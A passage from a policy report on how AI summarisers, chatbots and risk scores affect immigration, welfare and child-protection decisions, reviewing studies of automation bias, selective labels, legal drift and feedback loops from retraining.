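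In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by a campaigner at Open Rights Group and a co-author from SOAS University of London, Alsherif and Deen (2026) reply that this does not answer the objection, because officials read the text both tools generate before deciding. The tools therefore shape the information behind the decision, whoever signs it. Alsherif and Deen add that the Home Office does not require officials to check the output against the source.

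The two sides are partly addressing different questions. If officials read the whole transcript carefully, they have a good chance of finding the leaflets, and a bad summary does limited damage. But the duty to read everything does not require them to compare the summary with what they read, and an official who expects a story about a family feud may miss one sentence about a party. The quality checks that Norris described cover the official's handling of the evidence, not the accuracy of the summary.

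Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is too strong, because people read faster when they already know what a text is about. But the Home Office has not shown that faster reading explains the 23 minutes saved. It could test this by comparing how long officials keep each page of the transcript open with and without a summary.

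Officials who conducted the interview are better placed to notice an omission from the summary. In the inspector's survey, 73 per cent of respondents said that the interviewer always or often decided the claim in their unit. But memory fades between the interview and the decision, which is why the Home Office wanted a summary to refresh it. Officials were also leaving at an annual rate of 42 per cent in the year to May 2025, so some files must pass to a colleague who never met the applicant.

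The critics have not shown that the tools have changed any outcomes. Nobody has published how often officials' own notes contain errors or omissions, which would be the fair comparison. Some of the criticism is also overstated. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* says the tools are "being used by the Home Office in every asylum decision", but the inspector's survey showed that some officials with access to a tool did not use it. The paper also says the summaries have no quality assurance at all, yet it reports the results of the specialists' checks.

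Its point about applicants is stronger. An applicant can correct the record of the interview but never sees the summary, even though the applicant is the person most likely to notice that the leaflets are missing. The Home Office also does not tell applicants that it uses either tool. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* describes a legal opinion that not telling them is likely to be unlawful.

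### Dutch and American tools

Since the summer of 2026, the Dutch immigration service (IND) has been testing two assistants, Robin with about 100 staff and ChatIND with about 130. Robin can search and summarise documents and help to draft texts, but staff may give it only public or non-confidential information and may not use it for decision-making. ChatIND runs on the IND's own secure systems, so staff can use it on confidential material, for example to summarise a legal case file.

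ChatIND is therefore the closer equivalent of the Home Office's summariser. The IND's internal committee on algorithms classified both assistants as low risk. That rating is easy to accept for Robin but less obviously right for ChatIND, which can summarise the file of someone whose case is pending. The IND acknowledges that AI that plays a role in residence and asylum decisions could count as high-risk under European law. It has not yet evaluated either assistant, so there are no Dutch figures on errors or time saved. It has promised to list both in the national Algorithm Register once they enter daily use, whereas the Home Office's tools are still missing from the British equivalent.

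The US Social Security Administration's IMAGEN (Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation) tool helps staff find evidence in medical records. A disability file can contain years of notes from many doctors, and the judge needs the few pages that show what the claimant can still do. A tool that takes the reader to the original page avoids the errors that come with paraphrase. It can still miss a page, for instance because a doctor wrote "can't manage stairs" and the program was searching for a diagnosis.

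IMAGEN is one of the systems covered by the federal investment mentioned earlier. The agency has committed about $1.5 million of that investment so far. The Technology Modernization Fund expects the whole project to give adjudicators feedback as they work, improve accuracy and save potentially thousands of hours a year. These expected benefits are reasons for funding the project, not results, and they do not separate IMAGEN's contribution from the other systems'.

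### Machine-drafted decisions

Using a language model to draft a decision goes further than using it to summarise or search, because the text is supposed to set out the official's own reasons. The Home Office does not allow this use, but Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these incidents. In the inspectors' survey, 38 of the 252 officials said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones in interviews or decision-making, although the published results do not show how many had used them to draft a letter.

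A recent asylum appeal may show what can go wrong. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* reports that a Moroccan woman had fled with her child. She said she had suffered a forced child marriage, rape and years of severe abuse, and she feared that her husband, a convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned. The Home Office refused her claim, citing a July 2021 country policy note that supposedly showed Morocco could protect women in her position, but the Upper Tribunal judge could not find any such note.

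According to Bot Mutiny, the judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document. It is unclear which program the official used, if any, and people can also cite documents that do not exist, but language models are known to invent references. The citation supported the central reason for the refusal, and anyone who had tried to open the note before sending the letter would have discovered the problem.

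The woman at least received the letter, so she could challenge it and the judge could look for the source. An error in an interview summary can lead an official to disbelieve an applicant even if the summary never appears in the decision.

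## How advice changes what officials decide

An error in a summary or recommendation does harm only if the official relies on it. Suppose a tool recommends refusing a claim that the official should grant. An official who would have granted it unaided, but refuses it after seeing the recommendation, has relied on the tool too much. Automation bias is a general tendency to do this. An official who notices what the tool missed and grants the claim has corrected the tool's error. Sound advice can also help officials see their own mistakes. Some officials are too distrustful, so they reject sound advice and decide wrongly. Others follow advice mainly when it matches what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. They might readily accept a recommendation to refuse an applicant from a group they suspect of exaggerating, but question the same recommendation for anyone else.

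### Telling the responses apart

An agency's records rarely distinguish these responses, because they mostly show how often officials agreed with the tool. In the 2010s, staff in Polish job centres could change the profile a program computed for an unemployed person, but they rarely did. They may have relied on the program too much, or they may have checked the profiles and found them acceptable. Even an official who never looks at the advice will often agree with it. If the official and the tool are each right in 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases and make their mistakes independently, they will agree in 82 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

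A better study needs the right answer in each case and a record of what comparable officials decide without the tool. If officials do worse with wrong advice than with none, they are over-relying on it. If they still make mistakes when the advice is right, they distrust it too much or did not take it in. To test for selective adherence, the researcher must also keep the evidence and the advice the same and change only the person concerned, for instance by giving the applicant a different ethnic background.

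### Two Dutch lines of research

Kolkman, Bex and colleagues helped develop an AI system for traffic-violation appeals at a Dutch court and ran an experiment with users (*Justitia ex machina*, 2024). Legal experts decided differently with the system than without it. One of the researchers, Manuella van der Put, a senior judge in East Brabant, designed and tested a system for such cases as part of her doctoral research. According to Privacy-Web's *Kunstmatige intelligentie kan rechters helpen bij verbeteren efficiency en kwaliteit*, the court system had not put it into use.

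The experiment is good evidence that advice affects trained lawyers even in minor, routine cases. It is harder to say whether they decided better or worse, because whether a driver's excuse justifies cancelling a fine is partly a matter of judgment, and two experts can disagree without either being wrong. Kolkman and colleagues conclude that AI systems are best used to support legal decisions, and that the way the court handles these appeals may reduce some of the risks.

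Another set of Dutch experiments, first published in 2021, tested for automation bias and selective adherence. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This test is narrower than a comparison with no advice, because people who believed any confident prediction would follow the algorithm and the expert equally and so show no bias.

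In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference who or what had made the prediction. But the researchers did not find selective adherence when they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants. They ran that study shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not rule out that civil servants are less prone to this bias anyway.

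Some field evidence fits the same pattern. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received risk scores for defendants. The judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. The judges may have had legitimate reasons that the scores did not capture, so the study is weaker evidence of bias than an experiment would be.

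### A chatbot of known accuracy

Experiments with language-model advice are more recent. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. These caseworkers do not decide claims, but they have to apply the same eligibility rules as the officials who do.

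Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about realistic situations. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. Specialists who audit SNAP decisions had checked the answers. Thirty-one caseworkers got no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot between 53 and 100 per cent by choosing in advance which suggestions would be right.

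Caseworkers without help answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. Those with a poor chatbot (53 to 73 per cent accurate) reached 57 per cent, those with a medium one (80 to 93 per cent) 73 per cent, and those with a very good one (96 to 100 per cent) 76 per cent. Improving the chatbot beyond about 80 per cent accuracy therefore made little difference. Even when the chatbot gave only correct answers, caseworkers got 35 per cent of the hard questions wrong.

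The researchers also compared the effects of right and wrong suggestions on the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. They classed each question as easy, medium or hard by how well the unaided group did on it.

| Correct answers (per cent) | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 29.7 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| Medium (11 questions) | 22.2 | 53.9 | 79.1 |
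| Hard (20 questions) | 13.2 | 22.4 | 67.7 |
| All 35 | 18.5 | 38.0 | 72.9 |

The same group of people therefore showed both over-reliance and undue distrust. On easy questions, many caseworkers who would have known the answer gave it up for a wrong one. These figures also make it possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before it does more good than harm:

break-even accuracy = loss from a wrong suggestion / (loss from a wrong suggestion + gain from a right one)

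For easy questions this is 45.3 / (45.3 + 10.4), or about 81 per cent. It is about 56 per cent for medium questions and 17 per cent for hard ones. The estimate for easy questions is rough because it comes from four questions. The calculation also assumes that a chatbot's overall accuracy does not change how people respond to a given suggestion. That seems about right here, because caseworkers agreed with more and less accurate chatbots at similar rates.

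So advice that is right four times in five can be very valuable on questions that officials find hard and useless on questions they find easy. The two kinds are difficult to tell apart beforehand. Only 61 per cent of the questions that the SNAP specialists expected to be easy were easy for the caseworkers.

Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. They reported following about 70 per cent of its suggestions. Whether a caseworker followed a suggestion depended more on their general inclination to agree than on whether the suggestion was right. This is another reason to be cautious about the Home Office officials' impression that AI summaries had not influenced their decisions.

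Gosciak and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of trust. This may have been fairly reasonable, because someone who has no idea whether a chatbot is right half the time or all the time should not accept everything it suggests. The caseworkers had no good way to find out, since the researchers had asked them not to use Google or other tools, and the suggestions came without citations. Inattention probably contributed too, as 37 per cent of participants failed a demanding attention check. In an office, caseworkers could open the policy manual, though they might not have time to.

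The suggestions did not save time either. The median time per question was 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

The researchers also tested a real chatbot that the company Nava had built for these caseworkers. It answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76 per cent of a subset of 89 questions when it had to answer in free text. If it was equally accurate on easy and hard questions, 76 per cent would be slightly below the break-even point for easy ones.

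*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a report for Nava by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, emphasises the benefits for newer staff, whereas Gosciak and colleagues found that years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. The evaluation also included a 14-week pilot in ordinary work, during which use of the chatbot tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. In the experiment a suggestion appeared beside every question, but in practice caseworkers have to ask for one, and some evidently stopped doing so.

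### Recommendations that users can check

A second experiment gave people much better ways to check the advice. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles. A default judgment is one that the plaintiff wins because the defendant never responded, so the court has to notice any defects in the plaintiff's papers. The court receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year in debt collection cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

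The researchers built an assistant that assesses seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued within four years of the last payment. For each part of a requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", gives a short explanation and links to a quotation or table in the original file. Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes, then reviewed 12 real cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. They compared the students' answers with the majority label from three other law students for each case.

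Students with the assistant answered correctly about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for those without it, and took 26 per cent less time per requirement. Both differences are statistically significant. However, most requirements were satisfied in most cases, so the accuracy figures should be compared with the accuracy of always answering "satisfied".

| | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Accepting everything |
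|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (per cent) | 88 | 94 | 94 |
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 | 0 |
| Satisfied requirements wrongly rejected | about 140 | about 75 | 0 |

The last column and the counts follow from the published rates for each requirement. A reviewer who approved every request without reading it would have been as accurate as the students with the assistant, but would have missed every defect and so been no help to the debtors. The assistant's clearest effect was halving the number of false alarms. It also seems to have helped students find more real defects, though six of the eight extra ones concerned a single requirement, that the plaintiff must not ask for more than in the original complaint. The website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied when time ran out, so slower students may have missed some defects for that reason alone.

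Worledge and colleagues found that students using the assistant relied on it too much in some cases, accepting wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. But they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. They did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although these differences could be due to chance.

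The citations probably contributed to the better result than in the SNAP experiment, because a highlighted payment date takes seconds to confirm. But we can't tell how much they helped, because the two experiments also differed in their participants, questions and time limits, and no group of law students received the recommendations without citations.

The court's own attorneys might respond differently from the students. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had not refused any on the grounds the researchers audited, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The assistant could therefore help attorneys find many more defects than it helped suspicious students find with ten minutes per file. But an attorney with four minutes might also accept the assistant's answer of "satisfied" without opening the citation, which the experiment did not test.

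### Risk scores in child protection

The best evidence from real decisions concerns older and simpler tools. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing risk scores to its child-welfare hotline workers, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20 and drew on hundreds of administrative records about the family. If a child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or higher, the program marked the report for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

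A technical fault then caused the program to miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated them and compared the correct scores, the scores on the screen and the workers' decisions for 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. The decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones on the screen. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose risk the screen understated and about 30 per cent of the rest. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of the understated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

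The workers paid some attention to the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71 per cent of the reports that the correct model would have marked as mandatory, up from 58 per cent before, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45 per cent.

The workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, an inflated score made no clear difference to how often they investigated. When the program had wrongly marked a report as mandatory, they still investigated 57 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for all reports marked mandatory. This imbalance makes sense if workers fear missing an abused child more than investigating a family unnecessarily, but the family has to go through the investigation.

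De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the workers as able to identify faulty scores, but the data fit a more modest explanation equally well. Workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, including the correct versions of information the program got wrong. If they formed their own view and gave the score only some weight, their decisions would match the correct scores better even if nobody noticed a mistake. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, which may not be true of people hired later.

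The study could not show whether the scores made children safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial in a Colorado county, involving 4,681 children and about 170 child-protection workers between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided together which reports to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's likelihood of entering foster care within two years, estimated from past records. They did not have to use the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of cases where it was available.

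Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the p-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and Grimon and Mills had chosen the six components before the trial but had not decided how to combine them. Several checks support the result. For example, when a fault made the score temporarily unavailable, children who should have had one fared about the same as the control group.

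More surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more families overall or shift their investigations towards children with high scores, yet the children they chose were more likely to be at risk of harm. According to Grimon and Mills, the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, letting them concentrate on what the score left out. The teams' notes also contain more discussion of family structure and recent changes at home, which fits this explanation. A high score also does not always mean that another visit is needed, since investigators had already seen 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year.

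If this is right, advice can improve a decision even when the official doesn't follow it, and none of the usual measures of agreement would detect the improvement. Grimon and Mills also estimate that a rule requiring investigation above a certain score would probably have done worse than the teams.

The results on inequality are less certain. Without the score, Black children with below-average predicted risk were far more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With the score, this gap largely disappeared, but the trial included only 170 Black children. Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The February 2026 version corrects a software error in that test, and the reductions are still large but no longer statistically significant.

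### Timing, reasons, time pressure and blame

These studies gave officials the advice at different points, which may explain some of the differences in their results. In Colorado, the team heard the whole report before anyone looked up the score. In the SNAP experiment, the suggestion appeared together with the question. People who see advice late can compare it with their own view, but they may be harder to correct. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions about long texts with two AI suggestions to choose from. Sometimes a suggestion helped them find a passage they had missed. In other cases they seem to have rejected the right answer because they had formed a strong opinion on first reading. Having officials record a judgment before they see the advice would probably reduce over-reliance, but also prevent some useful corrections.

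Reasons can make advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of presenting an AI assistant to people who were judging whether statements were true. Some forms helped most when the assistant was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. A form that included search results and a list of evidence did better. It raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0 per cent, against 61.5 without help). Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations increased over-reliance and evidence that users could verify reduced it. The Danish choice to show old cases without their outcomes fits this approach.

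Showing workers in Allegheny County only the score, without its inputs, may have had an advantage. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers who saw the inputs might have spotted the fault, but might instead have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

Most officials are short of time, but there is limited evidence on how time pressure affects their use of advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, but much of the older research on automation bias is about pilots, and none of the newer experiments described here varied the time available. The Colorado teams had only minutes per report and still did not follow the scores mechanically, but they had colleagues to talk to and one person whose job was to look things up.

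Blame can push officials toward or away from following advice, depending on what others can see. In Allegheny County, a worker who wanted to close a report marked mandatory had to justify it to a supervisor, and decisions moved closer to the scores after the launch. In Colorado, where workers needed no approval to depart from a score, decisions did not move closer to the scores. The two places differ in other ways too, but the approval rule probably explains part of the difference. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports the opposite effect in an experiment with workers on an online job platform. They accepted about one-seventh fewer AI recommendations when a human-resources evaluator could see how much they relied on them.

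If an agency records only the cases in which officials override the tool, agreeing with the tool is safer for them, even if the agency tells them to think for themselves. The agency gains little protection from blaming the software. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (2025) found that citizens hold public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person.

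### How much discretion survives

Officials in these studies often overrode the advice. Workers in Allegheny County closed about a third of the reports marked mandatory, and caseworkers in Los Angeles rejected many suggestions that were right. But the frequency of overrides is a poor measure of discretion, because an official who rejects advice at random is not exercising judgment. It matters more whether the overrides depend on the facts of the case. They did in Allegheny County, at least when the score was too low, but mostly did not in the SNAP experiment, because caseworkers had little to go on except their own knowledge and the suggestion. The evidence therefore supports some confidence in officials who know the case from another source and have the time and freedom to use that knowledge, and much less in officials who know only what they learn from the tool.

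Most of the experiments also used questions with a right answer, such as whether a client can deduct a travel cost, so they are weaker evidence about cases in which the law allows more than one answer. The file that divided the Dutch caseworkers in Mascini's experiment was such a case. If all of those caseworkers had first seen a recommendation to refuse, some who would have granted a permit might have changed their minds. A test of accuracy would not count those changes as errors, but fewer applicants would get a permit that the law allowed. The study of Dutch traffic appeals comes closest to testing this, and the experts' decisions did change.

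## How past outcomes become entrenched

When an official who would have granted a permit refuses it on a tool's advice, the refusal goes into the archive, and the next version of the tool may be trained on it. This is one way past outcomes become entrenched, meaning that they persist because a tool built on them shapes new decisions. Even a tool that is never retrained can carry forward old mistakes, repealed rules and the effects of who appealed. It matters which of these problems is present, because a remedy for one may not fix another.

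### Mistakes that nobody appealed

According to Ankestyrelsen's *Udvidet statistik om kommunernes afgørelser efter serviceloven* (2024), the Danish Appeals Board decided 666 cases under section 41 in 2023. It upheld the municipality's decision in 331 cases, overturned it in 270 and partly overturned it in 65. If a model learned from the municipalities' original decisions in these cases, half of its labels would conflict at least in part with the Board's rulings. The share of decisions fully or partly overturned varied widely between provisions, from none of 87 about treatment to 41 of 60 about parents who train a disabled child at home.

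These figures do not show what share of all municipal decisions are wrong, because families who got what they asked for have no reason to appeal and some families with good claims give up.

Developers could replace each overturned decision with the Board's result, but this can create a new distortion. Suppose municipalities wrongly refuse 100 families in each of two groups. In the first group 40 families appeal and win, and in the second only 10 do, perhaps because fewer of them can find a lawyer. After the correction, 60 wrong refusals remain in the first group's records and 90 in the second's. A model trained on the corrected labels would treat the second group's claims as weaker, although the two groups looked the same before the correction.

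The LEGALESE team used only the Board's own decisions, which avoids this problem. But that archive contains only complaints. A family that gave up after the first refusal, or whose municipality paid at once, leaves no precedent for the next family.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

An agency could try to learn from the outcomes of its decisions instead of from the decisions themselves. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the difficulty of doing so, based on experience with a company that made small loans. If a model would have refused a borrower whom a loan officer had accepted, the repayment record showed whether the model or the officer was right. But if the model would have lent to someone the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective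 Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017). That study uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them.

Suppose that 100 visa applicants look the same on paper. Officials interview them and admit 60, of whom 3 overstay. A model trained on these outcomes would estimate the risk at 5 per cent and apply that figure to all such applicants. But the officials may have refused the other 40 because of something they noticed in the interview. The true rate among the 100 could be anywhere from 3 per cent, if none of the 40 would have overstayed, to 43 per cent, if all of them would have. The agency wanted to know the risk among all applicants, but the model estimates it only among those whom officials already considered safe, a problem that *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains. More records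 of the same kind would not narrow the range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives ranges instead of exact answers when the decision-maker saw facts that nobody recorded.

The missing outcomes don't always make a tool stricter. In the visa example, the estimate of 5 per cent may well be too low. The larger danger is that an agency finds out about only one kind of mistake. It can see which visitors overstayed but not which refused applicants would have left on time, so if it learns from the mistakes it can see, it will tend to refuse more people. In asylum cases, the harm to someone wrongly refused happens in another country, so the agency will rarely hear of it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that in child protection, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only among the reports that workers chose to investigate.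 Families whom workers seldom investigate will therefore look safer in the data than they are.

Labels taken from officials' decisions have no such gaps, because every case has a decision. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses experts' decisions where the experts are consistent and observed outcomes elsewhere. In simulations, this method did better than the alternatives except when the experts shared a bias. A shared bias is the hardest kind for an agency to notice, because no official stands out.

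### Archives older than the rules

Danish law on families' extra costs has changed twice in ways that a simple search tool would handle badly. In January 2024 the rules on support for children moved from the Social Services Act to the Child's Act, many of them unchanged or only reworded, according to Retsinformation, the official legal database. Section 41 became section 86, with almost the same test. In September 2025 the section number stayed the same but the calculation changed, and the law from Social- og Boligministeriet replaced the term "additional expenses" with "expenses that qualify for compensation". A tool that filtered its archive by section number would have discarded good precedents in 2024 and kept outdated ones in 2025. Caseworkers also need both sets of rules for a while, because families who already received the benefit stay on the old calculation until their municipality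 makes a new decision, which it must do by 1 September 2027.

Most old decisions are only partly out of date. A 2021 ruling may still be a good guide to whether a child's disability is "significant", but its calculation of the amount is useless for a family on the flat rate.

The meaning of a rule can also change without new legislation. Olsen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a retrieval tool must reflect changes in interpretation but described such changes as rare. The complaint about old matches in the team's later tests suggests that these changes are more common.

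In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) measured how well language models predict court decisions when their training data are old. The study used 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: peacetime (2008–2013), the years after the annexation of Crimea (2014–2021) and the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). The models predicted from the facts whether the court had granted, partly granted or dismissed the claim. One model trained on peacetime decisions had an average F1 score of 68.2 per cent on other peacetime decisions but 41.0 per cent on decisions from the invasion period.

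Training on peacetime data accounts for about 18 points of the 27-point drop. The rest arose because the newest cases were harder for every model. Even when trained on decisions from the invasion, the same model scored only 59.1 on them. Eighteen points is still a large loss when random guessing would score about 33. An ordinary reform changes a legal system much less than a war does, so most agencies should expect a smaller effect.

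### The loop between decisions and data

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that considers a borrower risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes it more likely that the borrower will default. When data change, developers usually retrain the model on the newest data, and then repeat this later. In symbols:

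θₙ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and D(θₙ) for the cases and outcomes that arise while version n is in use. Perdomo and co-authors call a model performatively stable if retraining on its own results would return the same model. Such a model may still be unfair. They prove that retraining reaches a stable model if, among other conditions, small changes to the model have only small effects on the data.

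A small example shows how much depends on what the tool displays. Suppose that two groups of applicants have identical facts, but officials in the past granted 60 per cent of claims from group A and 40 per cent from group B. Today's officials would grant 50 per cent in both groups if left to themselves. They give the tool a weight of 0.8 and their own judgment a weight of 0.2:

new grant rate = 0.2 × officials' own rate + 0.8 × the tool's figure

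If the tool always shows the old rates, the new rate for A is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 60 = 58 per cent, and for B it is 42 per cent. The gap stays at 16 points.

If developers retrain the tool after each round on that round's decisions, it next shows 58 and 42, and the officials then grant 56.4 and 43.6 per cent. Each round multiplies the gap by 0.8:

gap after n rounds = 20 × 0.8ⁿ

After five rounds, this is about 6.6 points. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Suppose part of the outcome (the "stable signal") does not depend on the model, and the rest follows the model's prediction with a strength below 1. Then the influence of the starting point is multiplied by that strength in every round. In the example, the officials' own judgment is the stable signal.

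Retraining closes the gap much more slowly if developers add the new decisions to the archive without removing the old ones. If the original archive is as large as one round of new decisions, the gap is still 12.3 points after five rounds.

Now suppose that the tool recommends "grant" whenever a group's past rate exceeds 50 per cent and "refuse" otherwise, instead of showing the rates. Officials then grant 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 90 per cent of A's claims and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 0 = 10 per cent of B's. Retraining doesn't change the recommendations, because 90 is still above the cut-off and 10 below it.

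| What the tool does | Gap after 1 round | Gap after 5 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the old rates | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Shows rates from the latest round only | 16 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Shows rates from all decisions so far | 16 | 12.3 | 0, but very slowly |
| Recommends "grant" above 50 per cent | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The tool with the cut-off would also look the most accurate. Its rule correctly predicts 60 per cent of the old decisions, but 90 per cent of the new ones once officials start following it. Perdomo and colleagues found something similar in an example with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. When predictions tend to be self-fulfilling, the model with the smallest error exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of toss.

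All these results assume that the two groups' facts are identical, since otherwise some of the gap could be lawful. They also assume that the tool can tell the groups apart (a postcode might be enough) and that there are too many cases for chance to matter.

The 16-point gap depends only on the old gap and the weight (0.8 × 20). That weight is high, given how often officials in the experiments described earlier rejected advice. With a weight of 0.3, the gap would start at 6 points, and retraining on the latest round would reduce it to about half a point by the third.

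The gap falls to zero only if officials' own judgment is independent and unbiased. If they would now grant 55 per cent to A and 45 per cent to B, retraining would reduce the gap to 10 points and no further. If new staff learn the job by using the tool, their own judgment will move towards its figures, and the gap could settle at another level above zero.

The size of the original gap hardly affects the result for the cut-off, because rates of 51 and 49 per cent would also lead to 90 and 10. The weight and the officials' own views affect it more. If their own views would now lead them to grant 70 per cent in both groups, B's rate would still fall to 14 per cent with a weight of 0.8. B's rate would rise above the cut-off only if the weight were below about 0.29.

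Retrieval tools can create a feedback loop without any retraining, because caseworkers may copy from the decisions they find. If ten caseworkers copy the same decision, the archive contains eleven nearly identical texts. These may fill the first page of a later search, and an official could mistake a single decision's reasoning for settled practice.

A feedback loop can also affect who applies. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes loops in which the system samples some groups less and less until they disappear from the training data. This could happen if members of a group hear that the agency always refuses people like them and stop applying.

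### A visa list and a child-protection score

The clearest real example is a tool the British Home Office used to sort visa applications, described in UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The tool rated each application red, amber or green, and an official who wanted to approve a red application had to justify this to a more senior officer. The Home Office also kept a list of suspect nationalities, and anyone with a listed nationality automatically got a red rating. A nationality could get onto the list through a high number of "adverse events", which included refused visa applications. Refusals could therefore keep a nationality on the list, which made further refusals more likely.

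The list worked much like the cut-off in the example, and somebody could update it without machine learning. About 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 per cent of red ones. This difference doesn't show how strong the loop was, because an accurate rating would also produce a lower success rate for red applications. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged the tool in court and argued that the feedback loop made it irrational, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory but stopped using it in August 2020, so no judge ruled on the argument.

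In Denmark, researchers built a tool called Decision Support to help social workers assess reports that a child might be at risk. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, obtained the model's formula through a freedom of information request and audited it. The developers had trained the model on about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015. They labelled a child as maltreated if any of three things happened within 180 days of the report:

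- the authorities placed the child outside the home
- they received a severe report, for instance of physical or sexual abuse
- they started a preventive measure, which could be as mild as practical help for the family

Social workers decide on placements and preventive measures, so a label based on those decisions partly records what the social workers did rather than what happened to the child. Hansen and colleagues add that wealthier families can buy similar help privately and so stay out of the data. They found more preventive measures in poorer municipalities (a rank correlation of 0.48), though this could also reflect greater need.

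The model turned nine facts into a score from 1 to 10, with the most weight on the child's age. A 17-year-old with no reports scored 8, while a newborn whose parents were reported for substance abuse scored 6. Hansen and colleagues think age became so important because the authorities receive more reports about older children and because the training data left out every child who had never been reported. Young children may be unable to tell anyone about abuse, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that they are safe.

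The formula also included earlier placements and preventive measures. With one small exception, these raised a child's score, so an unnecessary intervention could make the next report about the same child look more serious.

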